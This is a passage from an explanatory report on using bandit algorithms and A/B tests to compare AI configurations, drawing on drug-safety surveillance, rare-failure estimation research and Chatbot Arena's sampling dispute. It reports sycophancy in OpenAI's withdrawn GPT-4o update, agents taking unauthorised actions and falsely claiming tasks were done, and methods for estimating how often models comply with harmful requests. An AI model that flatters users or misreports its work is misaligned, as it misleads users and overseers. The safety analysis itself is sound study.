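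Heavy traffic also makes a bandit unlikely to stay long with a configuration that is clearly worse. It helps less when configurations are close, and not at all when they are tied. Williams and colleagues argue that the excess false alarms persist as data accumulate, which fits the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that the split between tied arms never converges to a predictable value. If configurations with equal rewards differ in how often they do harm, the bandit may settle on the more harmful one by chance.

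Drift becomes more misleading with scale, because more data shrink the random error but not the false difference. If the success rate in the two-week example rose by only 1 point, the pooled gap between the identical configurations would be about half a point. With 2,000 requests, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the gap is too small to detect. With two million, the gap is more than six standard errors and would almost certainly be statistically significant in a standard test. An AI developer who pools the data therefore can't ignore a trend this small, though a trial statistician reasonably can.

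High traffic lets a developer finish a test before much has changed, but a twenty-minute test covers only the people who are awake and what they want at that hour. A week-long test covers more kinds of use but gives conditions more time to change. That drift is manageable if each arm's share of traffic stays fixed within each day and the analyst compares the arms day by day.

That comparison still assumes that each day's conditions affect both arms equally. If only A uses a search tool, and the tool breaks on Thursday, A is the better configuration from Monday to Wednesday and may be the worse one afterwards. No single number describes the difference between them, and the developer has to decide whether the failure was an accident or a risk that comes with deploying A.

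## Surveillance of rare and delayed harms

A trial large enough to show that a treatment works is often too small to show that it is safe. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 82 percent chance of recording no such injury.

Observing no harms still gives an upper limit on the true rate. If a harm has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximate 95 percent upper limit is called the rule of three. If a bandit has cut one arm to 2 percent of 100,000 conversations, seeing no harms in those 2,000 rules out only rates above 0.15 percent, whereas seeing none in the other arm's 98,000 would rule out rates above about 0.003 percent.

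### The first rotavirus vaccine

American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. The manufacturer withdrew it 14 months later because it sometimes caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which the intestine folds in on itself. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition in 27 earlier trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, compared with one of 4,633 on placebo. Even if the vaccines had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would occur in vaccinated infants about 39 percent of the time.

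RotaShield's package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and after licensing, cases began to reach a national system that collects reports from doctors, manufacturers and parents. From two emergency investigations, CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing, so roughly one extra case would have been expected in the trials. The risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose, less after the second, and not at all after the third. All five cases in the earlier trials had followed a second or third dose, so they may have had little to do with the harm CDC later found.

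The maker of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, built a trial around this one harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, in which about 70,000 infants in 11 countries received the vaccine or a placebo in equal numbers. Even with 60,000 infants, the planners expected only eight cases of intussusception if the vaccine was harmless, so they aimed only for an upper confidence limit of at most 10 on the relative risk. With eight cases, the trial would meet that goal if no more than four were in the vaccine arm.

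A safety board could also recommend stopping the trial as soon as the number of cases among vaccinated infants crossed a preset boundary. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk crossed the boundary 85 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a harmless vaccine. RotaTeq passed, but *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites later studies in several countries that found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and a rival vaccine. That rate would produce about two extra cases at most among the trial's 35,000 vaccinated infants.

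RotaTeq clearly prevented diarrhoea, so an allocation rule that rewarded prevention would have assigned fewer infants to placebo, leaving too few for the comparison the trial was designed to make.

### Rofecoxib and a harm that was common

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks and strokes. These are common among older people with arthritis, so no single case looked suspicious. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, and found that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks among VIGOR's 4,047 rofecoxib patients and four among the 4,029 on naproxen. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the published explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Without a placebo arm,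 the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and an A/B test of two AI configurations has the same limitation.

APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events in 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

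The original report on rofecoxib put the start of the increased risk at 18 months, which made the drug a standard example of delayed harm. The journal corrected this in 2006. NEJM Clinician (2006) reported that the journal's statistical consultant found the data did not show shorter courses to be safe. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found no substantial change in relative risk over time and described the data as compatible with an early increase that lasted for a year after patients stopped the drug. The harm may therefore have begun early and taken 18 months to produce enough cases to notice. Similarly, if a test of an AI system detects no harm in the first month, the harm may be delayed, or it may have begun without yet producing enough cases to notice.

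Health records might have exposed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) analysed British general practice records as if each year in turn were the latest available. A signal appeared two years after launch when they compared the three months before a patient's heart attack, stroke or heart failure with earlier periods for the same patient, and three years after launch when they compared these patients with similar rofecoxib users who had had no such event.

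Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 83 percent with the first method and 18 percent with the second. Drift may explain part of the gap. Use of a new drug tends to rise over time, so a patient's latest months are more likely to include it than earlier ones, whether or not the drug does harm.

### Testing for harm every week

Reports from doctors and patients can reveal an unusual injury, but they miss most cases and give no reliable count of the people exposed. Vaccine regulators therefore also run repeated tests on health records. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer researchers, found 18 recent studies that used this approach, more than half of which tested weekly.

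An ordinary 5 percent test repeated every week would eventually raise a false alarm about almost any vaccine. The usual solution is a maximised sequential probability ratio test. Suppose analysts expect μ cases by a given week and observe c, with c above μ. They calculate

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ),

which measures how much better a raised rate explains the data than the expected rate does. They raise a signal when the result crosses a threshold, chosen in advance to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole surveillance period at 5 percent. With a threshold of 3.5, 14 cases against 7 expected would not be enough, because the result is 2.7. Twenty cases against 10 expected would give 3.9 and raise a signal.

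The method has caught real harms, including extra seizures in small children after the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine. It has also raised false alarms. Early data on the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues add that these tests have little power in the first months and work better for harms that appear soon after a dose than for cancers or kidney damage that take years to develop.

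The expected number of cases is often the weak point. About 78 percent of the studies in the review took it from records of earlier periods, which serve as a non-concurrent control. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement. Recorded seizure rates had been changing, probably because the participating health organisations were getting better at collecting data.

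Records can also change after the test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which four patients have an adverse event. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the period just after vaccination. All four fall in that period, which would happen by chance 1.2 percent of the time, so the test raises a signal. If a later review moves one event outside the period, the probability of a result at least as extreme rises to 11 percent. Silva and Maro propose assuming a maximum number of such errors in advance and setting the thresholds to allow for them. An AI developer whose software flags harmful conversations for people to check later would face the same problem.

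### A bandit can commit before the harm is visible

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives a realistic rate for a serious problem in a chat product. The company estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07 percent would be about 560,000 people. The figure counts people who showed possible signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed, and OpenAI warned that it could change materially as its methods improved.

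Suppose that 0.07 percent of conversations with configuration A lead to some harm and that configuration B doubles the rate to 0.14 percent. Each user has one conversation. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of conversations needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. This comes to about 33,600 per arm, or 67,200 in all.

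B also gets more thumbs-up, 51 percent against 49 percent for A. After about 6,800 conversations per arm, a lead of that size means a 99 percent probability that B is more popular. By then the developer can expect about five harms from A and ten from B. If the arms were equally harmful, 15 cases would still split at least that unevenly 30 percent of the time.

Thompson sampling would now give A about 1 percent of new traffic. The harm comparison needs 26,800 more conversations from A, and collecting them at that rate would take 2.7 million new conversations overall. The table shows how the total depends on the split and on how the developer detects harm.

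| What the developer wants to detect | Share of traffic for A | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A two-point lead in thumbs-up | 50% | 13,600 |
| A doubled harm rate | 50% | 67,200 |
| A doubled harm rate | 2% | 583,000 |
| A doubled harm rate, using an imperfect detector | 50% | 875,000 |

The third figure is too low because A would record only about eight harms, too few for the normal approximation behind the formula. A test based on exact counts would need closer to 900,000 conversations.

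The last row assumes software that catches 90 percent of harmful conversations but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. About 94 percent of the flags for A are then false. Doubling the true rate raises the share of flagged conversations only from 1.06 to 1.12 percent, an increase that takes 13 times as many conversations to detect. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with rare medical conditions, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Human reviewers would remove many of the false alarms, but OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable.

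Harmful behaviour may also be popular, as it was in the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that could undermine users' judgement or control and found that users rated them favourably, at least in the short term. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The finding is a reason to doubt that a thumbs-up indicates safety, but it doesn't show that users generally prefer harmful replies.

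### Harms that surface later

Delays in detecting harm can make the favoured arm look safer even when the arms are identical. Suppose configurations A and B each harm one user in 1,000, and each harm comes to light two weeks after the conversation. In the first two weeks, each arm gets 50,000 users. In the next two weeks, the bandit sends 90,000 users to B and 10,000 to A. At the end of the fourth week, only harms from the first two weeks have surfaced, 50 in each arm. Dividing these by all users so far gives a rate of 0.036 percent for B and 0.083 percent for A.

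The developer can fix this by counting only users it has followed for the full two weeks. The RotaTeq trial followed every infant for at least 42 days after each dose, and some vaccine studies wait 12 weeks for records to become complete. The right period is harder to choose for an AI system because a wrong answer about medicine may cause harm within hours, while dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop.

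Moving users between arms also makes it harder to tell which arm caused a delayed harm. If a user spends a month with A, switches to B and suffers a crisis a week later, a simple count attributes the crisis to B, even if A caused it. The rofecoxib data suggest that a risk can last for a year after exposure ends. Keeping each user in one arm throughout the test avoids most of these errors, but a bandit can then change the allocation only for new users.

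### Repeat users and small groups

The rule of three assumes independent cases. If 2,000 conversations come from 200 heavy users, and whether the harm occurs depends entirely on the user, the developer has only 200 independent cases. Observing no harm then rules out only rates above 1.5 percent of users, ten times the 0.15 percent limit that 2,000 independent conversations would give.

The required sample also grows when outcomes for the same user are correlated. If each user has m conversations and the correlation is ρ, it grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 33,600 conversations per arm to about 94,000. Some harms may also depend on how much a person uses the product. In the British records, rofecoxib's risk was clearly higher only in patients who had taken it continuously for more than three months. An experiment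 that assigns each request to a configuration separately would miss such a harm, because most heavy users would have received both configurations.

A harm confined to a small group can be hard to detect in the overall rate. Suppose the usual rate is 0.07 percent and B triples it, but only for the 1 percent of users who have a particular illness. The overall rate rises to only 0.0714 percent, and detecting that increase would take about 57 million conversations per arm. Within the group, 11,200 per arm would be enough. But an arm with 2 percent of 100,000 conversations would include only about 20 people with the illness, and seeing no harm among them would rule out only rates above 14 percent.

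The developer has to know which group to examine. If it searches hundreds of groups after the test, some will look badly affected just by chance. Many AI products also do not record the characteristics that matter, often for good privacy reasons.

### What a lopsided test does well

A bandit gives a very precise estimate of the harm rate of the arm it selects most often. If B receives 980,000 of a million conversations and causes harm in 0.14 percent of them, the developer will see about 1,370 cases and can estimate the rate to within about 5 percent of its value. That is enough for a company that has decided to withdraw any configuration with a harm rate above 0.1 percent. If the developer also knows that the baseline rate is 0.07 percent, the sequential test described earlier would typically flag B after roughly 14,000 conversations, however few A had received. But the baseline is hard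 to trust, because an exam season or a news event could double the rate in both arms.

The bandit can also respond to harm directly. After five harms from A and ten from B in 6,800 conversations each, Thompson sampling guided only by harm would give A an 89 percent probability of being safer and send it 89 percent of traffic. A conventional test would not yet have found a significant difference. Over the next 100,000 conversations, that allocation would lead to about 77 harms on average, compared with 105 under an even split. This approach protects users, and the case for using it is strong when harms are quick to observe and accurately recorded. Wilson and colleagues found that few medical trials have tried it.

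Most developers would want a single reward that covers both usefulness and harm, and would have to decide how many thumbs-up outweigh one injury. In the example, B gets 20 more thumbs-up and causes 0.7 more harms per 1,000 conversations. The algorithm will send more conversations to B unless each harm counts for more than about 29 thumbs-up. A much higher weight protects users better but makes the reward noisier, so a few chance cases can swing the allocation.

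### Estimating rare behaviour without live traffic

A developer can also study rare failures by sampling from a model directly, which requires no users and works even for an arm that no longer receives traffic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. They estimate the probability of compliance for each of several hundred requests, then extrapolate from the ten highest to estimate the probability for the worst request in a much larger set.

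The extrapolation relies on a regularity in these extreme values. If p is the compliance probability for the worst request in a set of n, then −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.0045 percent for the worst of 100 requests (−ln p = 10) and 0.09 percent for the worst of 1,000 (−ln p = 7). The factor is 0.7, and applying it twice more gives a forecast of −ln p = 3.4 for the worst of 100,000, a probability of about 3 percent.

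Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but too coarse to distinguish a harm rate of 0.07 percent from one of 0.14 percent. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that users would keep making the same kinds of requests after release.

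Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that judging a model by a single reply can be misleading. The open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most probable reply to each. When they drew 10,000 replies per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

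A relative of inverse-probability weighting can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers from fewer replies. Researchers alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give therefore counts as a thousandth of a case. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

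Innocent rewording of a request often changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude. In one case, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The brute-force comparison used only 10,000 replies, enough to check the larger estimate but too few to check the smaller one. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that harmful answers are rare across the topic. Angell and colleagues also needed access to the model's weights, relied on another model to judge harm, and tested only small open models that answered a single message without a separate reasoning stage.

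Other researchers are trying to study rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Progress is uneven. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways of generating realistic examples of a model's rare behaviour. It found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples and fine-tuning the model on them.

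These methods estimate what a model will write, but whether a reply injures someone also depends on who reads it and what they do next. For a harm that builds up over many conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest adding a simulated user, but the estimate would then depend on how closely the simulated user resembled the people most at risk.

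## Live experiments that allocate traffic among models

Companies divide live traffic among AI models to find the best configuration and then send everyone to it, to keep several models running and route each request to whichever suits it, or to introduce a new release gradually in case it turns out to be worse. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers more than 100 papers that combine bandits with language models. The best-documented cases optimise user satisfaction, accuracy or sales, and few involve a live experiment with results that outsiders can check.

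### Finding the best configuration

TensorZero makes software that passes an application's requests to language models. TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes a bandit in this software that searches for the configuration with the highest average reward. The bandit uses Track-and-Stop rather than Thompson sampling, which tends to give the runners-up too little traffic to distinguish them from the leader. Track-and-Stop estimates which split of traffic would identify the best configuration soonest and updates that split every few minutes. It stops once the evidence for the leader is strong enough to keep the chance of a wrong choice to 5 percent, however often anyone checks the results.

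The company reports that in simulations, not live traffic, adaptive sampling reduced the average time to find the best configuration by 37 percent compared with an even split. Both methods used the same stopping rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the shares. However, the company promotes the software and also chose the simulated cases.

TensorZero also ran a demonstration with four arms, pairing each of two Claude models with each of two prompts. The task was to extract the names of people, places and organisations from text, and the reward was an exact match with the correct answer. After about 1,000 requests, the algorithm was sending 78 percent of traffic to the two leading arms. It declared a winner between requests 959 and 1,255 and closed the other three arms. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests would be expected to appear about once in the whole experiment.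 The software optimises a single metric, although TensorZero plans to support several.

A bandit can also get stuck on the wrong arm. JustAI uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose which version of a marketing email or notification to send. Its *Tuning Bandits at Fleet Scale* reports that a mediocre version of one onboarding email received about 82 percent of sends for six months, while better versions received very few.

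The firm blames its prior, which started every new version with the equivalent of 1,000 sends at the typical success rate. Suppose the typical open rate is 33 percent, the leading version has a well-established rate of 38 percent, and a new version gets 42 opens from its first 100 sends. The prior lowers the new version's estimated rate to 33.8 percent, and Thompson sampling would give it about 1 send in 600. With the uniform prior from the chatbot example, it would get about 80 percent of sends.

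JustAI made its estimates less certain without changing their averages, and adjusted each day's results for how well all versions did that day. The mediocre version's share fell to about 5 percent. Conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, were 12.6 percent higher than in a group of users held out for comparison. This is a vendor's account of one email campaign, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about AI models. The failure is more informative, because a strong prior can entrench a leader just as early bad luck does in the runs that Fan and Glynn describe.

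The firm does not use very rare outcomes to decide how its bandits allocate traffic. It calculates that detecting a 20 percent difference between versions would take about 450 days for an outcome that occurs once a day, and about 7,000 days for one that occurs 0.06 times a day.

JustAI had also permanently reserved up to a quarter of its traffic for random assignment. Letting that share shrink as evidence accumulated raised conversions by 3.5 percent on one message and 10 percent on another. The change makes sense for marketing, but it removes random traffic that a safety analyst would need.

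### Routing each request to a suitable model

A router can use a contextual bandit, which uses each request's features to choose an arm. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, a paper by Poon, Dai and colleagues for a 2026 conference, describes an algorithm that represents each request as 384 numbers. For each model, the algorithm learns a formula that predicts from these numbers whether the user will be satisfied. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does, and picks the model with the highest total. If the user is dissatisfied, the algorithm adds the failed answer to the request and chooses again, for up to four attempts in total. Other versions keep the cost of each request within a budget.

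The tests used six models and four sets of benchmark questions, with correctness as a proxy for user satisfaction. The basic router answered 72 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 51 percent for the best single model. Retries explain much of this gap, because the router got only 48 percent right on its first attempt. A grader told the router whenever an answer was wrong, which someone asking a chatbot about a drug interaction often can't do.

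The most accurate version, which plans its spending to use strong models early, averaged 75 percent overall and 71 percent on the first attempt. Its reported first-attempt score of 60.4 percent on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, is hard to explain, because the six models' individual scores add up to 60 percent. Even a router that always chose correctly could get at most about 60 percent on its first attempt, and only if no two models solved the same problem. The single models and the router may have been tested under different conditions, which would make the gain from routing difficult to judge.

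Poon and colleagues did not measure safety or test the router on live users. A deployed router would also produce misleading safety records. If it sends the hardest medical questions to the strongest model, that model may give a larger number of harmful answers than the others, even though they would have done worse on the same questions. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because the router's algorithm, like UCB1, chooses without randomness. Assigning a small share of each type of request at random would allow a fair comparison of the models.

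### Ramping up a new release

The bandit closest to a safety tool limits how many people receive a new version. In *Balance Risk and Reward*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, Li, Mao and Bojinov ask the developer to set a budget for the total loss from a release and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The loss is how much worse users fare on the new version than they would have on the old one. Nobody can observe how those users would have fared on the old version, so the algorithm estimates it from the control group.

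If R is the total effect of the release (negative when the new version is worse), B is the budget, written as a negative number, and δ is the tolerance, the requirement is

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm divides the tolerance among the stages of the release. With a 5 percent tolerance and ten equal stages, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5 percent. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to calculate the largest number of users who can receive the new version while keeping the risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's share. It never gives the new version to more than half of the users, because the aim is to reach an even split quickly and compare the versions with the most statistical power.

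In one set of simulations, with 500 users per stage, a budget of 500 units and very vague initial assumptions, the formula exposes 13 users in the first stage. If the new version is worse by one unit per user and the first results show exactly that, the formula still exposes 139 users in the second stage. Exposure rises tenfold despite the unfavourable evidence because the algorithm expands as fast as the budget allows. The algorithm limits the total damage, but a developer who wants to stop as soon as a version looks harmful needs a separate rule.

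Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated releases for each of several kinds of outcome, with a 5 percent tolerance for exceeding the budget. Between 1.2 and 1.5 percent of releases exceeded it when the effect of the new version stayed constant, compared with 18.3 percent when the new version got steadily worse from stage to stage. The algorithm estimates the risk of the next stage from the results of previous ones, so it can expose too many users if the release deteriorates as it expands.

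They also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn. Privacy rules kept them from using individual records, so they simulated users from the statistics for each stage. With one choice of budget, the algorithm's schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's staff had used. A Thompson sampling rule started too aggressively or expanded too slowly, depending on how they tuned it. The comparison with LinkedIn's schedule is a useful check that the algorithm's schedule is realistic, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm protects users in a live release.

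The loss in these tests was a business metric. A developer could count injuries instead, but would then have to change how the algorithm estimates risk. If the early stages recorded no injuries in either arm, the paper's formula for estimating variability from past data would give zero. With the estimated risk at zero, the algorithm would expose half of all users at the next stage. To avoid this, the developer would have to start with a cautious assumption about the harm rate and relax it only as evidence accumulated.

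### Chatbot Arena's sampling rule

The best-documented public case of adaptive sampling among AI models is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped start in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a score for each AI model. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the votes between them, excluding ties.

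Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a sampling rule that favours the pairs of models about which another vote would be most informative. If a pair has n votes and the variance of its results is V, its chance of selection is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)).

With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 400. The rule allocates traffic to improve precision rather than to favor winners, so it avoids the bandit's tendency to give weak arms very little traffic. The analysis corrects for the unequal sampling with inverse-probability weighting.

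In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random sampling needed 54 percent more data than this rule to estimate the win rates of individual pairs with the same precision, but only 5 percent more to estimate the models' overall scores, which the public sees.

The site did not keep to this rule. In LMArena's *two year celebration*, the operators explain that they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and new models more often to rate them quickly. Favoring the best models makes the site more like a bandit, since a model that wins votes then gets more traffic.

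### The dispute over unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million votes and 243 models. It found that individual models from Google and OpenAI had appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent. The site had also cut 205 models to almost no traffic, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

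LMArena's operators answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they favour the best models, whoever makes them. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that sampling is typically uniform, with adjustments, and that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site sets.

That defence does not apply to retired models, which never received the later prompts. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025.

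Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D in 90 percent of comparisons on the first type but only 20 percent on the second. Tasks on the simulated site were mostly of the first type at the start and gradually shifted towards the second. If D retired halfway through, B was never compared with it on the tasks where D was stronger, and B ended up ranked higher than it did when all four models continued. The researchers invented the win rates to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulation does not show how much retirements distorted the real leaderboard.

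Unequal traffic also gives some developers more of the site's prompts to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate against a competing model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test built from Arena prompts. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not establish a similar gain on the live site. The result is still a reason for concern when developers train models on the same traffic that is used to rank them.

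### Testing many variants in private

The more serious charge was that some companies tested many unreleased variants and published only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. The operators replied that their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. That policy, published by LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, does allow anonymous tests. But the operators also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier wording had evidently left this unclear.

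Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces the winner's bias described earlier, and the two sides disagree about its size. The paper gives two figures from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators object that such a simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that picking a truly better variant is not a bias. In their own simulation, with identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a win rate from 50 to about 52 percent.

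Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap could easily be due to chance. But a company can exploit chance by publishing only the higher score. With confidence intervals of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical variants would score roughly 20 points too high on average. The operators' figure is lower because it assumes more votes per variant, and the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

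New votes reduce the bias further, because they arrive after the selection. LMArena promised to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. If the score combines 3,000 old votes with the 2,000 new ones, about 60 percent of the bias remains, whereas using only the new votes would remove it.

Llama 4 raised a different problem. Meta tested one variant and released another, so the score was for a model that the public could not download. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that the tested variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The current policy requires a developer who wants an early score published to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

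### Live safety data

No developer appears to have published a safety test of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in which a bandit divided live traffic. Companies run other live experiments, such as Anthropic's test of plan mode in its coding tool Claude Code, and they may run bandits without publishing the results. No public data would let anyone calculate how often such a bandit selected a more harmful configuration.

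Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study of Chatbot Arena did not cover safety. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added an Alignment Index in October 2026, based on real sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks. It tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of having finished a task. This is the closest public equivalent to a live safety comparison of frontier models. The index does not appear to affect how traffic is allocated, since the site's sampling policy lists only leaderboard integrity and user experience as reasons to adjust a model's share of traffic.

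The changelog also shows that fair comparisons are hard to obtain from live use. In March 2026 the site began turning 10 percent of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Random selection did not prevent either bias, so Arena added terms for both to its statistical model.

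Arena has also had to correct its measures of agents' behaviour. Its steerability score used to record whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to include every turn it could judge. Arena could recalculate past results, but if a bandit had used the old score as its reward, it might already have sent more users to the models that made more mistakes.

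## Incident reports from ChatGPT and Claude

No developer appears to have published a live safety test that used a bandit algorithm, so the nearest public evidence comes from ordinary releases that went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained in some detail how faulty configurations reached their users in 2025 and 2026. Neither company mentions a bandit in these accounts. The accounts provide direct evidence about A/B tests, canary releases and software updates, but any lessons about adaptive allocation have to be inferred.

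### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update, which had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

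At the time, OpenAI checked each candidate model in four ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding. It ran safety tests that could block a launch, though these dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

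The April update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company went with the positive results over the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The fault probably arose in training. OpenAI refines its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

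OpenAI therefore used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to test it. If people reward flattery, the training produces more of it, and the result looks like an improvement in the A/B test. Researchers already had evidence that people reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a more accurate one.

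### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested them on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

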